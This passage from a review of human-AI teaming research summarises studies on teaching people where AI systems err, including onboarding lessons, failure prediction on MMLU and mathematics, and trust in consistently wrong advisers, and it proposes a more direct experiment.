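With a note beside each doubtful case, people don't have to remember or recognise the system's weaknesses. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested whether people can learn these weaknesses beforehand. Their program searches for groups of similar cases in which people would do better to change how they use the AI system. A language model then describes each group. To make the description more precise, the program looks for cases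 outside the group that seem to match the description and cases inside the group that match it poorly, then has the language model rewrite it.

In each lesson, a participant tries one case from a group and learns whether they and the system were right. They then see a description of the group, how accurate people and the system are on it, more examples, and a rule about whether to use the system for that group.

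The main experiment asked people whether there was a traffic light in a blurred photograph of a road. Each condition had about 50 online workers, who judged 20 photographs:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the system, no lessons | 77.2% |
| After full lessons | 82.6% |
| After practice and feedback without rules | 80.4% |
| No lessons, but a recommendation beside each relevant photograph | 81.4% |
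| Full lessons and recommendations | 79.9% |

Only full lessons led to significantly higher accuracy than using the system without lessons. People who took them also pressed a button to accept the system's answer more often, on 25.5% of photographs instead of 16.5%.

The group that had practice and feedback without rules is the most informative comparison with the debugging exercises. It scored 2.2 percentage points lower in accuracy than the group with full lessons, a gap that could easily be chance. Its practice examples also came from a different program, Domino, so the rules were not the only difference between the two groups. Everyone in the experiment, including people without lessons, had seen a card with the system's accuracy on several kinds of photograph, such as 62% on those with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none.

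In a second experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5. Lessons had no effect on their accuracy, which was 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. People who got recommendations without lessons scored lower, at 69.8%, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-3.5 alone was right on 72.9% of the questions and people alone on 52.8%, so people who doubted its answer often had no better one of their own. Mozannar and colleagues add that GPT-3.5's short explanations often expressed uncertainty, which may already have warned people about some of its mistakes.

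### Predicting when a language model will fail

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that accuracy was the wrong way to judge these lessons, because someone may know that a model will probably get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it. They repeated the MMLU study with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, and asked the participants whether they would use the model for each question. Eighteen of the 20 predicted the model's failures better after the lessons, and the average improvement was large (Cohen's d = 0.88).

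This is encouraging, but there was no control group, and people answered the same questions before and after the lessons. The results also varied widely by subject. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that did not fit the questions. A rule about a bug class can therefore do harm if people misjudge which cases belong to it.

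A short list of rules may also leave out most of a model's errors. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Even someone who learned to expect errors on that skill would have no warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. The share covered might be somewhat higher, because the researchers left out one skill on which accuracy was zero. Both models are now old, and other ways of sorting the problems might reveal larger groups of errors.

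Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the easiest pattern, an adviser that is wrong every time. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions about science, facts, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, and the students learned the right answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer.

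In the fifth conversation, the students adopted the adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, and 61% of the time if it had always been wrong. They had noticed the difference, since they rated the adviser that had always been wrong as incorrect much more often. Many still adopted its answer, perhaps because they had been unsure about the last question. In experiments without feedback, a good record gave the adviser no advantage. People accepted a consistently wrong adviser's answer 48% of the time and a consistently right adviser's answer 38% of the time.

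### Learning that a system errs and learning where

These experiments suggest that learning that a system makes mistakes has a different effect from learning which cases it gets wrong. People who learn only that it makes mistakes have a reason to follow it less in general. This tends to raise RSR and lower RAIR, and it lowers accuracy when the system is better than the person. People who know which cases it gets wrong can overrule it in those cases and keep following it in the rest, so both measures can improve.

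This distinction fits the debugging exercises, the woodpeckers and the traffic lights. It also fits the assembly-line game that Bansal and colleagues ran in 2019, in which workers learned to overrule an adviser whose errors could be described simply.

None of these studies tests the distinction directly. The debugging study and the traffic-light study differed in their tasks, proportions of mistakes and kinds of feedback. The traffic-light study came closest, but its result was inconclusive. Mozannar and colleagues also cite an earlier study of their own in which participants had to describe a simulated system's weak areas themselves. Only half described them accurately, and those who did performed significantly better afterwards. But people who are good at spotting such patterns may also be better at the task.

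People who know where a system fails may also have no better answer of their own, as with many of the MMLU questions. Knowing this then helps only if they can reverse the system's answer, ask someone else or put off the decision.

A direct test would show two groups the same mistakes in the same proportion and tell only one group what the mistakes have in common. The researchers would then measure RAIR and RSR on new cases, with enough wrong answers from the system to measure RSR properly. They would also need a third group that gets the description without practice, since reading one sentence takes much less time than doing eight exercises.
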